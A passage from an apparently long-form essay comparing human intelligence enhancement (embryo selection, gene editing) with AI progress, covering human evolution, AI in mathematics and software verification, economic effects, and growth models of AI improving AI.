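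Medicine has gone roughly the way he hoped. In 2023 a team at Stanford turned a paralysed woman's attempted speech into text at 62 words a minute, about two-fifths the speed of ordinary conversation. In January 2024 Elon Musk's company Neuralink gave its first implant to a paralysed man, who used it to move a cursor by thought.

These devices restore abilities that illness or injury took away. Making a healthy person more intelligent is a different problem, because healthy people can already exchange information with a computer through their eyes, ears and hands. An implant would have to add to those channels, a problem Vinge called "vastly more intractable". He thought it might work if the electrodes were in place while an embryo's brain developed, and he proposed trying this in animals. That method wouldn't help adults, so it would be as slow as genetic enhancement.

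### How embryo selection works

Companies already sell one biological method, embryo selection. A clinic fertilises several eggs through IVF, and a laboratory reads each embryo's DNA. A company then computes a polygenic score for each embryo by adding up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants, and the parents choose which embryo to implant. Selection doesn't change any DNA, so the parents can get at most the best of the children they might have had anyway.

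The average benefit, compared with picking an embryo at random, is

expected gain = *m* × *s* × *r*.

Here *m* is how far the best of several random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 1.16 for five draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The spread, *s*, is the standard deviation of the genetic differences in IQ among siblings. The accuracy, *r*, is the correlation between the scores and those genetic differences, so it is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0 for a useless one.

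*Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) used a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among a couple's embryos. This is correct if genes account for half of the variance in IQ and half of the genetic variance lies within families, since √(15² × ½ × ½) = 7.5. With a perfect predictor, selecting the best of ten embryos would then gain 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. The blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) compares this gain to the difference between a clerical and a professional job.

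Extra embryos soon add little to the intelligence gained from embryo selection. Choosing from a hundred instead of ten would raise the gain by only 63%, and a typical IVF cycle produces about five. Improving the genetic predictor helps more, because the gain is proportional to the predictor's accuracy.

### What real predictors achieve

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, simulated the embryos that real people might have had and scored them with the best data of the time. Their score explained 4.3% of the IQ differences in a group of young Greek men. If genes account for half of all differences, the score captured 8.6% of the genetic part, and its accuracy was the square root of that, 0.29. The formula then gives a gain of 3.4 IQ points for the best of ten embryos. The simulations gave about 3 points, and about 2.5 for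 the best of five. Karavani and colleagues expected a score that explained four times as much to double the gain.

Companies now claim slightly better results than that. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, the American startup Nucleus presented a model in September 2026 that explained about 19% of the differences in cognitive ability within families. The company's figure of 14.3 IQ points compares the highest-scoring of ten embryos with the lowest. Parents who would otherwise have picked at random can expect only half as much, about 7.2 points.

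A rival company, Herasight, has published tests of its own score. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) compares siblings, which matters because a score can look accurate among strangers merely by reflecting which families are better off. Among 4,642 pairs of siblings in Britain, the score's standardised effect on a noisy reasoning test lasting only a few minutes was 0.355, or 0.456 after correcting for the noise. The best of ten embryos would gain 5.8 points on the first figure and 7.4 on the second. The correction is reasonable, since genes affect ability and not luck on the day of the test. However, Herasight keeps its exact method secret, so outsiders can't check the score itself.

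| Predictor | Gain from the best of 5 | Gain from the best of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect, with a spread of 7.5 (Shulman and Bostrom) | 8.7 | 11.5 |
| 2019 score (Karavani and colleagues) | 2.5 | 3 |
| Nucleus, 2026 (Radar Digital) | 5.4 | 7.2 |
| Herasight, 2026, before and after correcting for noise | 4.4 to 5.6 | 5.8 to 7.4 |

Both companies tested their scores on adults. Nobody has yet followed selected embryos into adulthood to see whether the gains appear.

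Even if the averages are right, a particular couple can be disappointed. Karavani and colleagues considered a score that explained 15% of the variance in IQ. A child chosen from ten embryos would have an expected IQ of about 106, with a 95% chance of an IQ between 88 and 125, and about one child in four would fall below the population average. They also looked at 28 large families whose children had grown up, using height because its scores were more accurate. Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* reports that the child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the family's average in five.

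### Repeated selection and gene editing

A single round of selection can't go beyond what the two parents carry. Shulman and Bostrom considered a way round this called iterated embryo selection. Scientists would pick the highest-scoring embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat. If each round took six months, ten generations would take five years. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* suggests that the method could in theory raise a trait by several standard deviations (for IQ, one standard deviation is 15 points). The main obstacle is that eggs and sperm are difficult to make from stem cells.

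Such large gains are also the hardest to trust, because companies build their predictors from data on people alive now, and after ten rounds the embryos would have combinations of variants that no living person has. A small error in the score, or a harmful side effect that nobody had thought to measure, could grow with every round. The children would also be less closely related to the couple raising them, which Shulman and Bostrom thought would put some parents off.

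Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA directly. The essay *Embryo editing* discusses a genetic variant that a 2015 study associated with a difference of about half an IQ point. Given the weak genetic predictors available then, one such edit would have added as much as embryo selection, and further edits could add more. At half a point each, a gain of 15 points would take about thirty successful edits.

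That assumes every edited variant is a cause of the difference. A variant can be associated with intelligence only because people tend to inherit it together with a nearby variant that does affect intelligence. This hardly matters when choosing between embryos, since the chosen embryo has both, but editing the wrong variant would achieve nothing. Each edit also risks damaging DNA elsewhere. The first gene-edited children, whose birth a Chinese scientist announced in 2018, had edits aimed at a single gene to make them resistant to HIV. Making dozens of edits for a trait as complicated as intelligence would be far riskier.

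### What five points would do, and when

A small rise in average IQ would greatly increase the number of people with very high IQs. When the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, about one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If the average rose by 5 points, about one in 260 would, nearly three times as many. A country with 50 million adults would have about 190,000 such people instead of 67,000. If they make a large share of important discoveries, a 5-point rise could matter far more than its size suggests.

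On Nucleus's figures, getting those five points from embryo selection would require practically every child in the country to be conceived by IVF and picked from five embryos. If only 1% of parents took part and their children, who would otherwise have been average, gained 7 points each, those children would be about four times as likely as others to exceed 145. But the total number of people above 145 in the country would rise by only 3%.

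The children would then have to grow up, and someone born in 2028 won't turn 20 until 2048. Even if every baby from 2028 onwards came from a selected embryo, selected people wouldn't make up half of those aged 20 to 60 until 2068. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection on its own to have "significant (but likely not drastic) impacts" over fifty years, which fits this timeline. Embryo selection would be very slow compared with recent progress in AI.

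Ordinary changes in how people live have already had a similar effect. Test scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century, according to *SRG 4*, a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. At that rate, a whole population gains five points in 17 years without embryo selection. Researchers have several explanations for the rise, which may be ending. It's unclear how much of it reflects better thinking rather than familiarity with tests. Still, the rise suggests that better schooling or health might compete with genetic selection at this scale, and would help adults sooner.

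### Why some people prefer this route

The economic newsletter post *Why 'great genes' matter for the American economy* attributes Silicon Valley's interest in smarter babies partly to worries about falling birth rates and partly to a fear that people will need more intelligence to manage AI safely. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician who worked on AI safety for years before co-founding the Berkeley Genomics Project, shares the second concern. He thinks a more intelligent generation would be more likely to solve the problems that superhuman AI poses, or to decide wisely whether to build it.

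Amplified people would start out with human feelings and attachments, while nobody can be sure what goals a new kind of machine would have. A gradual rise in intelligence would also leave time to notice mistakes. Vinge wrote in 2010 that people who were themselves becoming smarter might find the change as easy to follow as past technological revolutions. Amplified humans might also guide whatever came next.

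The plan's weakness is its timetable, because if AI far more capable than people arrives in the 2030s, children born now will still be at school. The plan therefore needs either slow progress in AI or an agreement to hold it back for decades. Such an agreement would also give today's researchers much longer to work on the problem. Brilliant people also might not choose to work on safety, and some would probably join AI companies and speed up the technology.

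### Objections to genetic enhancement

Most of the data comes from people of European descent, and the scores work less well for everyone else. Herasight's own tests found that its score kept about 66% of its effect among African Americans and 59% among East Asian Americans, so a gain of 7.4 points would shrink to roughly 4.9 and 4.4. Other scores do much worse. Emily Merchant, quoted by UC Davis, says a leading score for years of education explains about 15% of the differences in schooling among unrelated white Americans, 5% among siblings, and almost none among people of colour.

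The same genetic variants can affect several traits at once. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, from the group that did the 2019 study, warns that a genetic tendency towards higher IQ is associated with a higher risk of anorexia and autism. Herasight's researchers checked 20 psychological traits in children aged nine and ten and found mostly favourable associations, with no increase in autistic symptoms. That is mildly reassuring, but it can't rule out problems that appear later in life or that nobody measured. In a radio report carried by WYSU (2026), Susan Klugman, a former president of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, worries that parents could choose an embryo prone to a terrible disease that the testing had missed.

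Consent is harder to weigh. An embryo can't consent to being selected or edited, but neither can a young child consent to the school or country their parents choose. The objection is stronger against the riskier methods, because the first people born from repeated selection or dozens of edits would be test subjects for the methods' safety and could pass any damage on to their children.

Many parents seem willing to set such doubts aside. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which 61% of people were willing to screen embryos for traits unrelated to health. When asked in general terms, people favoured screening for disease over screening for intelligence. But when 1,467 Americans had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease. Once some parents select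 embryos, others may feel they have to. In *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, Fechtel (2026) accuses companies such as Herasight of pressing parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life.

### A sinister elite?

Vinge feared that amplifying individuals would create a "rather sinister elite", and even thought that a mind built from scratch might be kinder. But he also noted, as a reason for hope, that losers in the modern world often copy the winners' methods or join their enterprises. An advantage that others can buy or copy within a few years is much less dangerous than one that stays in a few families.

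Embryo selection can cost as much as $50,000, plus thousands more for IVF, according to WYSU, so at first it would mostly be available to the rich. But a gain of seven IQ points wouldn't create a separate ruling class in one generation. Rich families already pass on money, schooling and useful friends, and the gain would be hard to see in any one child, since siblings conceived without selection routinely differ by more than that.

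Over several generations, who marries whom would matter as much as the price of selection. If two people who each gained 7 points have children together, the children inherit all 7 points on average, and another round of selection might add nearly as much again. If each of them marries someone from an unselected family, their children inherit only half the gain. After three generations of selecting and marrying among themselves, a group might be 15 or 20 points ahead of where it would otherwise have been. That would take most of a century, during which prices would probably fall and the methods would spread. Repeated selection or editing, if either worked, could produce the same gap in a single generation, and Vinge's adjective would fit that change much better.

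Merchant worries less about a genetic divide than about what the technology could do to social institutions. If schools or employers came to believe in the scores, accurate or not, children with high scores could get more attention and better opportunities, and children whose parents couldn't afford a test might lose out.

Governments have a terrible record in this area. The eugenics movement of the early twentieth century led to forced sterilisation and mass murder, as Carmi Lab recalls. The United States is now closer to neglect. Embryo screening is legal there, and much of the restraint comes from bodies that can't ban it. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025) places the selection of nonmedical traits outside the scope of reproductive medicine. In September 2026 an advertising watchdog recommended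 that Nucleus change or drop some of its claims, after finding no proof that the company could tell which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal. Waters, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *The False Promise of Polygenetic Risk Scores and Genetic Screening*, call federal oversight "fragmented and inadequate" and want Congress to step in.

A national programme to produce more intelligent citizens is still speculative. At today's top price, selecting embryos for a million births a year would cost $50 billion, excluding IVF, and the first results would take two decades. Repeated selection would suit a state better, because the high initial cost could be spread over many children. It would also suit a dictatorship better than a democracy, since the children would be less closely related to the people raising them and fewer parents would volunteer. No government could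 make the children grow up faster, so a rival that put the same money into AI would probably see a return long before the first of them left school.

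## How much intelligence changes by itself

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute most human power to tools, knowledge and organisations. Vinge and Bostrom attribute it to better minds, and expect even better minds to gain control over the world in the same way. Both claims are partly about human prehistory, which has left a good deal of evidence. AI now provides another kind of evidence, because by late 2026 it had transformed some types of work and barely changed others.

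### Large brains and a long wait

Three million years ago our ancestors had brains of about 450 cubic centimetres, slightly larger than a chimpanzee's. By about 300,000 years ago, the age of the oldest known fossils of our species, brains had reached roughly their present size of about 1,350 cubic centimetres. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago, so our species has spent about 96% of its existence as foragers. Neanderthals, whose brains were at least as large as ours, never farmed.

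Skulls went on changing shape until perhaps 35,000 years ago, so the brain's organisation may have kept improving after its growth stopped. But the first farms appeared more than 20,000 years after that. In 2001 Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued that farming was delayed because ice-age weather was too dry and changeable, and the air held too little carbon dioxide for crops to do well. After the ice age ended, people took up farming independently in the Near East, China, New Guinea and the Americas within several thousand years. Those populations had lived apart for much longer than that, so a sudden improvement in everyone's brains is an unlikely explanation.

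A great increase in intelligence can evidently take a very long time to have its largest effects. Human intelligence was still useful in the meantime. Before farming began, foragers had settled every continent except Antarctica, which no other ape had come close to doing.

### Comparing children with apes

A larger brain might make people better at every kind of thinking, or mainly at learning from one another. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested these two possibilities in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. If people have more general intelligence than apes, preschool children should beat apes by a similar margin at everything. If people are specialised for learning from others, the children should be about level with apes at handling objects but well ahead in dealing with other minds.

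The researchers tested 106 chimpanzees at African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia, and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each spent three to five hours on the same 16 tasks. The physical tasks included keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing quantities and choosing a suitable tool. The social tasks included following someone's gaze and copying a solution after watching a demonstration.

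| Share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The children and the chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but the children scored about twice as high on the social ones. The gap was widest in copying, the skill that matters most for passing on knowledge.

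People designed and ran the tests, which might have favoured the children. Herrmann and colleagues reply that in earlier studies with the same social tasks, it made no significant difference whether apes dealt with a person or with another ape. They take more seriously the objection that what sets people apart may be a general ability to understand hidden causes, including other people's thoughts. That would explain why the children also did better on three physical tasks that required working out a cause before touching anything.

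The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the toddlers matched much older apes on the physical tests. The experiment is strong evidence that children are unusually good at social learning from an early age, but weaker evidence that adults owe their engineering skill to what others taught them, because a child's brain also keeps developing for years.

### Shared knowledge or better brains

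The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people dominate the planet because they accumulate knowledge over many generations, including a great deal that no individual could work out alone. Some of his best examples are intelligent people who lacked the right knowledge. In 1861 three members of an expedition across Australia were stranded at Cooper Creek and tried to live on nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ate. The explorers didn't prepare it safely. Two of them died, and the third survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

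Knowledge can also disappear from a group whose brains haven't changed. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older members of an isolated Inuit community in north-west Greenland. The survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks or bows, and they went without them for about forty years, until other Inuit arrived and taught them how. Henrich concludes that a group's technology depends on its size and how well connected its members are, which fits Kremer's comparison of the Old World with Tasmania.

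Henrich's theory also suggests another reason our ancestors' brains grew: the growing stock of know-how made larger brains worth the energy, because there was more to learn. Yudkowsky took this long expansion as a sign that extra thinking kept bringing benefits. If Henrich is right, some of the benefit that Yudkowsky credits to cleverness came from having better teachers.

One reply is that culture does very little for a brain that can't absorb it. Kanzi the bonobo grew up around people and their tools, but he learned only 200 symbols. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* argues more generally that individual brains matter. It describes five basic designs of nervous system, each of which made new kinds of thinking possible. In a flatworm, signals mostly run one way, from the senses through the brain to the muscles. An insect's brain has loops that keep a signal active for a while, so the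 insect can connect events that happen at different times. The human brain can also reorganise its own flow of information to suit a task. Flatworms couldn't make up for their lack of loops by sharing what they know.

Nobody has found a single ability that accounts for human technology. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* reviews the usual candidates, such as tool use, abstraction and learned traditions, and finds that other animals have nearly all of them to a lesser degree. It also raises the possibility that humanlike intelligence evolved several times among our close relatives, and that our ancestors drove the others to extinction. Researchers still dispute whether our ancestors wiped out the Neanderthals. If they did, a modest advantage was enough for one species to eliminate a near-equal, which is a more worrying precedent for rivals in AI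 than the much larger gap between people and chimpanzees.

The two explanations are more compatible than their supporters sometimes suggest. Brains and culture seem to multiply each other's effects, so increasing one helps more when the other is already large. This makes it hard to credit either with a fixed share of human success.

If individual brainpower matters most, the owner of the single best AI model has the advantage. If Henrich is right, the number and variety of AI systems matter more, along with how quickly one system's discovery reaches the rest. AI does well by Henrich's standard. A trained model starts with much of what people have written, so it doesn't have to build up that knowledge over generations as we did, and its copies can share skills.

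But copies of one model tend to share the same blind spots, so a million of them wouldn't contribute as much as a million independent inventors. Much of the know-how Henrich describes also came from trial and error. Over generations, people learned to make poisonous plants edible, often without understanding why the method worked. AI systems could organise many trials at once, but they would still have to wait for the results.

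### Work that a computer can check

In mathematics, results come back almost immediately, and AI made some of its fastest progress there in 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November was the most famous result, but an earlier project shows the speed better. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long, and experts took months to verify it. Mathematicians had long wanted a version that a computer could check, and in 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a multi-year community effort to write one. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude completed such a version in 11 days, working largely by itself. It wrote 13 million lines in the proof-checking language Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems, or about 2,700 a day.

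Automatic checking makes that pace possible. Lean checks whether each step is valid, regardless of how persuasive the explanation around it is. An AI system can therefore fail thousands of times, learn which attempts worked, and keep going without waiting for a person. The Fermat project translated a proof whose central ideas Wiles had already supplied, but the Riemann project required a new proof, so AI's progress in mathematics includes discovery as well as translation.

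People still played a part in some of these discoveries. When Claude produced a result about the Riemann zeta function in the summer of 2026, its early responses expressed doubt about the finding. It reached the final result only after what Anthropic calls "some encouraging prompts". The prompts took people little time, but the result might not have appeared without them.

The same methods apply to software, where they have more practical consequences. Programmers usually test a program by running it on many inputs and looking for failures, but this can miss rare ones. Formal verification proves mathematically that certain failures can't occur. It used to be so laborious that verifying one operating-system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which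 Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse) and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

The guarantees are narrower than "123 secure libraries" suggests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they cover 239 particular ways of running the code, with inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one type of computer. Within those limits, the programs finish without crashing or misusing memory, but they could still give wrong answers.

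Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in *AlphaProof Code* (2026) that the code behind the messaging app Signal has several important security properties, such as keeping past messages secret if an attacker later steals a key. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. To rely on the proofs, people have to trust about 26,000 lines that define what "secure" means and how the processor behaves.

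A proof checker can't check whether those 26,000 lines describe what users want. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easy to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove. They work for a company that sells verification, so they stand to gain if experts are still needed, but the Signal project supports their argument. The trusted part is about 0.4% as long as the proofs, and a mistake there could make the rest irrelevant.

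Verified software is a fair example of thinking that gives someone more control over the world. Once a library is repaired, every product that uses it can be rid of the weakness, and attackers can no longer exploit it there. But the products' makers have to install the repair first, and they do that at their own pace.

### Work that waits on people or matter

Ordinary software development shows what happens when only part of a job speeds up. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. They then compared the two groups at successive stages of the work.

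Developers who had adopted all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. Their commits, or saved batches of changes, rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and their releases of finished software by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the fact that people still review code and manage releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, lower than the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy.

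These numbers don't measure quality directly. A release might contain far more than it used to, in which case 30% understates the gain, and much of the extra code might be padding. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, and some may have done so just before a busy period. Demirer and colleagues reduced that risk by matching developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and by running the same analysis on coding tools that don't use AI.

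They also looked at whether people used the new software. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, particularly in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four marketplaces studied, and more apps now fail to attract even a small audience. The apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover the good ones. Better AI could do more of the reviewing and improve the apps, but it can't give people more time to use them.

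The waits are longer in medicine. Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to design drugs, took about 18 months to get from a biological target to a candidate drug for a fatal scarring disease of the lungs. It had chosen the molecule by 2021, but the results of a 12-week trial comparing the drug with a placebo in 71 patients did not appear in a journal until 2025. Getting this early answer took at least twice as long as designing the molecule, and the trial was still too small and short to establish that the drug works.

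Greater intelligence could still help by choosing better drugs to test. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. If AI cut the failures to five in ten, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs, although each would take as long to test as before. Yudkowsky expects this sort of gain from better thinking rather than faster thinking. Nobody will know whether it is real until many more AI-designed drugs have finished their trials.

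Data from past experiments can sometimes replace new experiments. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein in minutes or hours, where laboratory work may take months or years. It can do this because it learned from about 170,000 shapes that experimenters had collected since the 1970s. In fields without such an archive, someone has to build one first, and a more intelligent machine can speed that up only if it has laboratories to work with.

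### Why national output says little so far

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that building data centres has raised American output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% counting the rise in share prices that came with it. The effect is small because most of the equipment comes from abroad. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of output, but imports made up about 1 percentage point of that.

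Furman's 0.3% covers only the demand that construction creates. It leaves out any gain in productivity, so it doesn't measure what AI can do, and data centres full of idle chips would have given the same result. He also thinks he can see early signs of a productivity gain, but calls them "debatable and not large".

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly find that AI has had small effects on productivity so far. They think the recent improvement in American productivity probably has older causes. They also find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. This light use fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of slow diffusion, but it gives little evidence of how much a firm would gain by using AI for everything.

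Machine intelligence depends on expensive physical infrastructure. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion. The expected American buildout would take an average of 3.6% of national output a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the country's canal, railway or electrification booms. Running AI at a large scale requires chips, land, power and lenders, and whoever supplies them has some influence over how the AI is used.

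### Influence over people

Someone who can change enough minds doesn't need to own factories or laboratories, because other people will provide them. Persuasion could therefore turn intelligence into power without many of the usual delays. But Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that persuading people to act against their own interests is one of two areas in which AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people.

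Experiments have shown that talking to a chatbot can shift people's political opinions. That doesn't refute the prediction, because people give up very little by changing an opinion and don't always vote differently as a result.

A persuader also has to get people to join the conversation, and in politics the other side can use AI too. A company whose assistant talks to hundreds of millions of people already has their attention, and pushing them all slightly in the same direction might matter in a close election.

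Even an AI system that out-argued every professional would have influence more like a very gifted politician's than like the control people have over chimpanzees, although it could hold a million private conversations at once, which no politician can do.

### Measurements that would settle it

Both sides expect AI systems to score higher on tests, so higher scores won't resolve the disagreement. It would be more useful to measure how much more the systems get done in the world each time they become more capable, and whether that gain shrinks with each improvement.

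The quickest way to find out is to look at software, where Demirer and colleagues have already compared several generations of coding tools. Autocomplete raised releases by about 10%, and agents that work alongside a developer raised them by about 20%. The total increase was 30%, so the newest agents, which work unattended, added little, though developers had not been using them for long. If later generations double or triple the number of releases, and people use the new software, human review was only a temporary obstacle. But better programming can't remove the limit if code keeps multiplying while releases and use stay flat.

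In medicine, researchers could compare how often AI-designed and conventional drugs succeed in large trials and how long they take to reach patients. A higher success rate for AI-designed drugs would show that better thinking can make up for slow experiments. For the economy as a whole, the best test would compare profits and output per worker at similar firms that adopted AI deeply at different times, because national figures mix the value of AI with the number of firms that use it.

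An experiment could also test Henrich's account on machines. Researchers would give one very capable model the same computing budget as a large group of weaker, varied models that share their discoveries, then have both work on a practical problem using real experiments. If the group consistently did better, the number and variety of minds would deserve more attention than the intelligence of the best one. Bostrom's comparison between Kanzi and Witten would look much stronger if the single model pulled further ahead with each generation.

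Researchers need a more realistic test of AI persuasion than a single conversation. People would hear from AI on both sides, have a personal stake in the outcome, and be free to leave. The test would measure what they did months later and whether more capable models had a larger effect on their behavior.

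## Whether AI that improves AI would keep speeding up

Much of the progress in medicine and software has to wait for patients, reviewers and users. AI research has fewer such delays because most of it happens on computers. If AI did all of the work, each improvement would add to the workforce for the next one. Chalmers's argument depends on this loop continuing for many rounds. But good ideas tend to get harder to find, so progress could speed up, hold steady or slow down, depending on which effect is stronger.

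### More researchers, harder problems

Economists have an equation for this contest, which Jones published in 1995 and which Ord applies to AI. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *L* the amount of research labour. At any moment, *A* rises at the rate

δ *L*^λ *A*^(1 − β).

Here δ is the productivity of a single researcher. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. When λ is 1, twice as many people make progress twice as fast. When it is 0.6, they are only about one and a half times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. When β is 0.4, each doubling of *A* cuts the percentage growth that a fixed staff can achieve by about a quarter.

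A human staff of constant size would therefore make slower and slower progress in percentage terms. AI changes this because the technology is also the labour. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. With computing power *C*, this means that *L* = *CA*, and the rate becomes

δ *C*^λ *A*^(1 + λ − β).

Dividing by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to *A*^(λ − β) if the company adds no chips. If λ is larger than β, this rate rises as the software improves. If β is larger, the rate falls even though the AI workforce keeps expanding.

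The ratio λ/β measures the returns to research effort, roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Chan and colleagues call this ratio *r*, whereas Ord uses *r* for the exponent 1 + λ − β. The two numbers usually differ, but both are above one exactly when λ is larger than β.

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
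|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort, λ/β | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Ord's exponent, 1 + λ − β | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 times | 1.15 times |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 21 months |
| Time for all ten doublings | 2.9 years | 10 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. They would take five years at a steady pace. Swapping two modest numbers changes whether they would take a little under three years or a decade.

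The model describes a growing number of equally capable researchers, which Ord calls a "labour explosion" rather than an *intelligence* explosion. He suggests treating the model as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent whenever that helped more than adding researchers. Nobody has yet modelled Good's original idea satisfactorily, partly because there is no agreed way to measure intelligence.

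### Very fast growth without an endpoint

In the faster case above, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than four years. As with Kremer's population model, researchers don't expect the equation to hold that far. Ord argues that the infinite endpoint is much harder to reach than the equation implies, even as an idealisation.

Because the equation raises *A* to a power, any faster-than-exponential growth it produces reaches infinity on a definite date. If the rate of increase were instead proportional to *A* log *A*, *A* would eventually overtake every exponential curve but remain finite on every date. This could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number grew, because there were more colleagues to learn from. On its own, this is a narrow possibility, and a little extra duplication of work would prevent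 it.

Ord's other correction matters more. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but developers have to design, train and test a system before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time. If it can never fall below three months, there can be at most four rounds a year. If each round made AI ten times as efficient, the gain over the year would be extraordinary but finite, at ten-thousandfold.

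For AI capability to reach infinity by a definite date, the rounds of improvement would have to shrink towards zero fast enough that their total length was finite. Rounds of two years, one year, six months and so on would all be over within four years, but rounds of one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on would never end, because their sum grows without limit. If the rounds shrink fast enough, capability would reach infinity even if each one added only a fixed amount.

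An AI system can already complete some rounds of improvement in seconds by rewriting its scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. But Ord expects the gains from this to run out soon if the model itself stays the same. Designing better pretraining, the long first stage of a model's training, takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades.

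He considers it plausible that growth would speed up while AI replaced human labour and the rounds got shorter, then continue at a high but steady exponential rate, and finally level off. It might level off far below the best possible intelligence, for example at the limit of what neural networks or silicon chips can do. None of this makes the process safe, because if AI made research ten times as fast and then never sped it up further, companies would still make a decade of progress every year.

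### Estimates from past AI research

Chan and colleagues rely on Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates of the returns to research effort in three branches of AI research. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, and values above one imply that progress would accelerate. The uncertainty is large, and for two of the three branches the 90% range extends below one, in one case to 0.38.

If those returns lasted and nothing else got in the way, full automation would make AI progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Averaging the three branches gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency would take 76% as long as the one before. At the recent pace, the first doubling would take four and a half months, and progress would be about ten times as fast as today after eight or nine doublings.

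The ratio of λ to β determines whether progress speeds up, and the difference between them determines how fast. The averages look odd when used to work out that speed, because a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas Ord's model assumes that extra researchers get in one another's way. A likely explanation is that companies were adding chips over the same period, so the estimates include some of the chips' effect in the researchers' effect.

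If λ were 0.6 and the ratio stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years instead of a year and a half. It would also require about 20 doublings, which means software would have to become almost a million times as efficient without reaching any limit, compared with a few hundred times in the original calculation.

Chan and colleagues agree that rising computing power probably makes the estimates too high. Some software improvements, including the transformer design behind today's language models, bring large gains only when developers train models at a very large scale. The estimates also measure research labour by counting the people who publish papers in a field, which is crude and could make the results too high or too low. Other omissions could make the estimates too low. Most leave out improvements made after pretraining and ignore the possibility that one brilliant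 AI researcher could achieve more than any number of mediocre ones.

Better figures for the past wouldn't fully settle the question. Returns that are above one today may fall below one later, and eventually they must, as AI approaches physical limits. Ord adds that measurements over any limited period can't establish whether growth will explode, because slow growth at one stage can be followed by faster growth at another. An estimate above one is still evidence for an explosion, but weaker evidence than it would be if crossing a single threshold decided the outcome.

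### Chips, data and waiting

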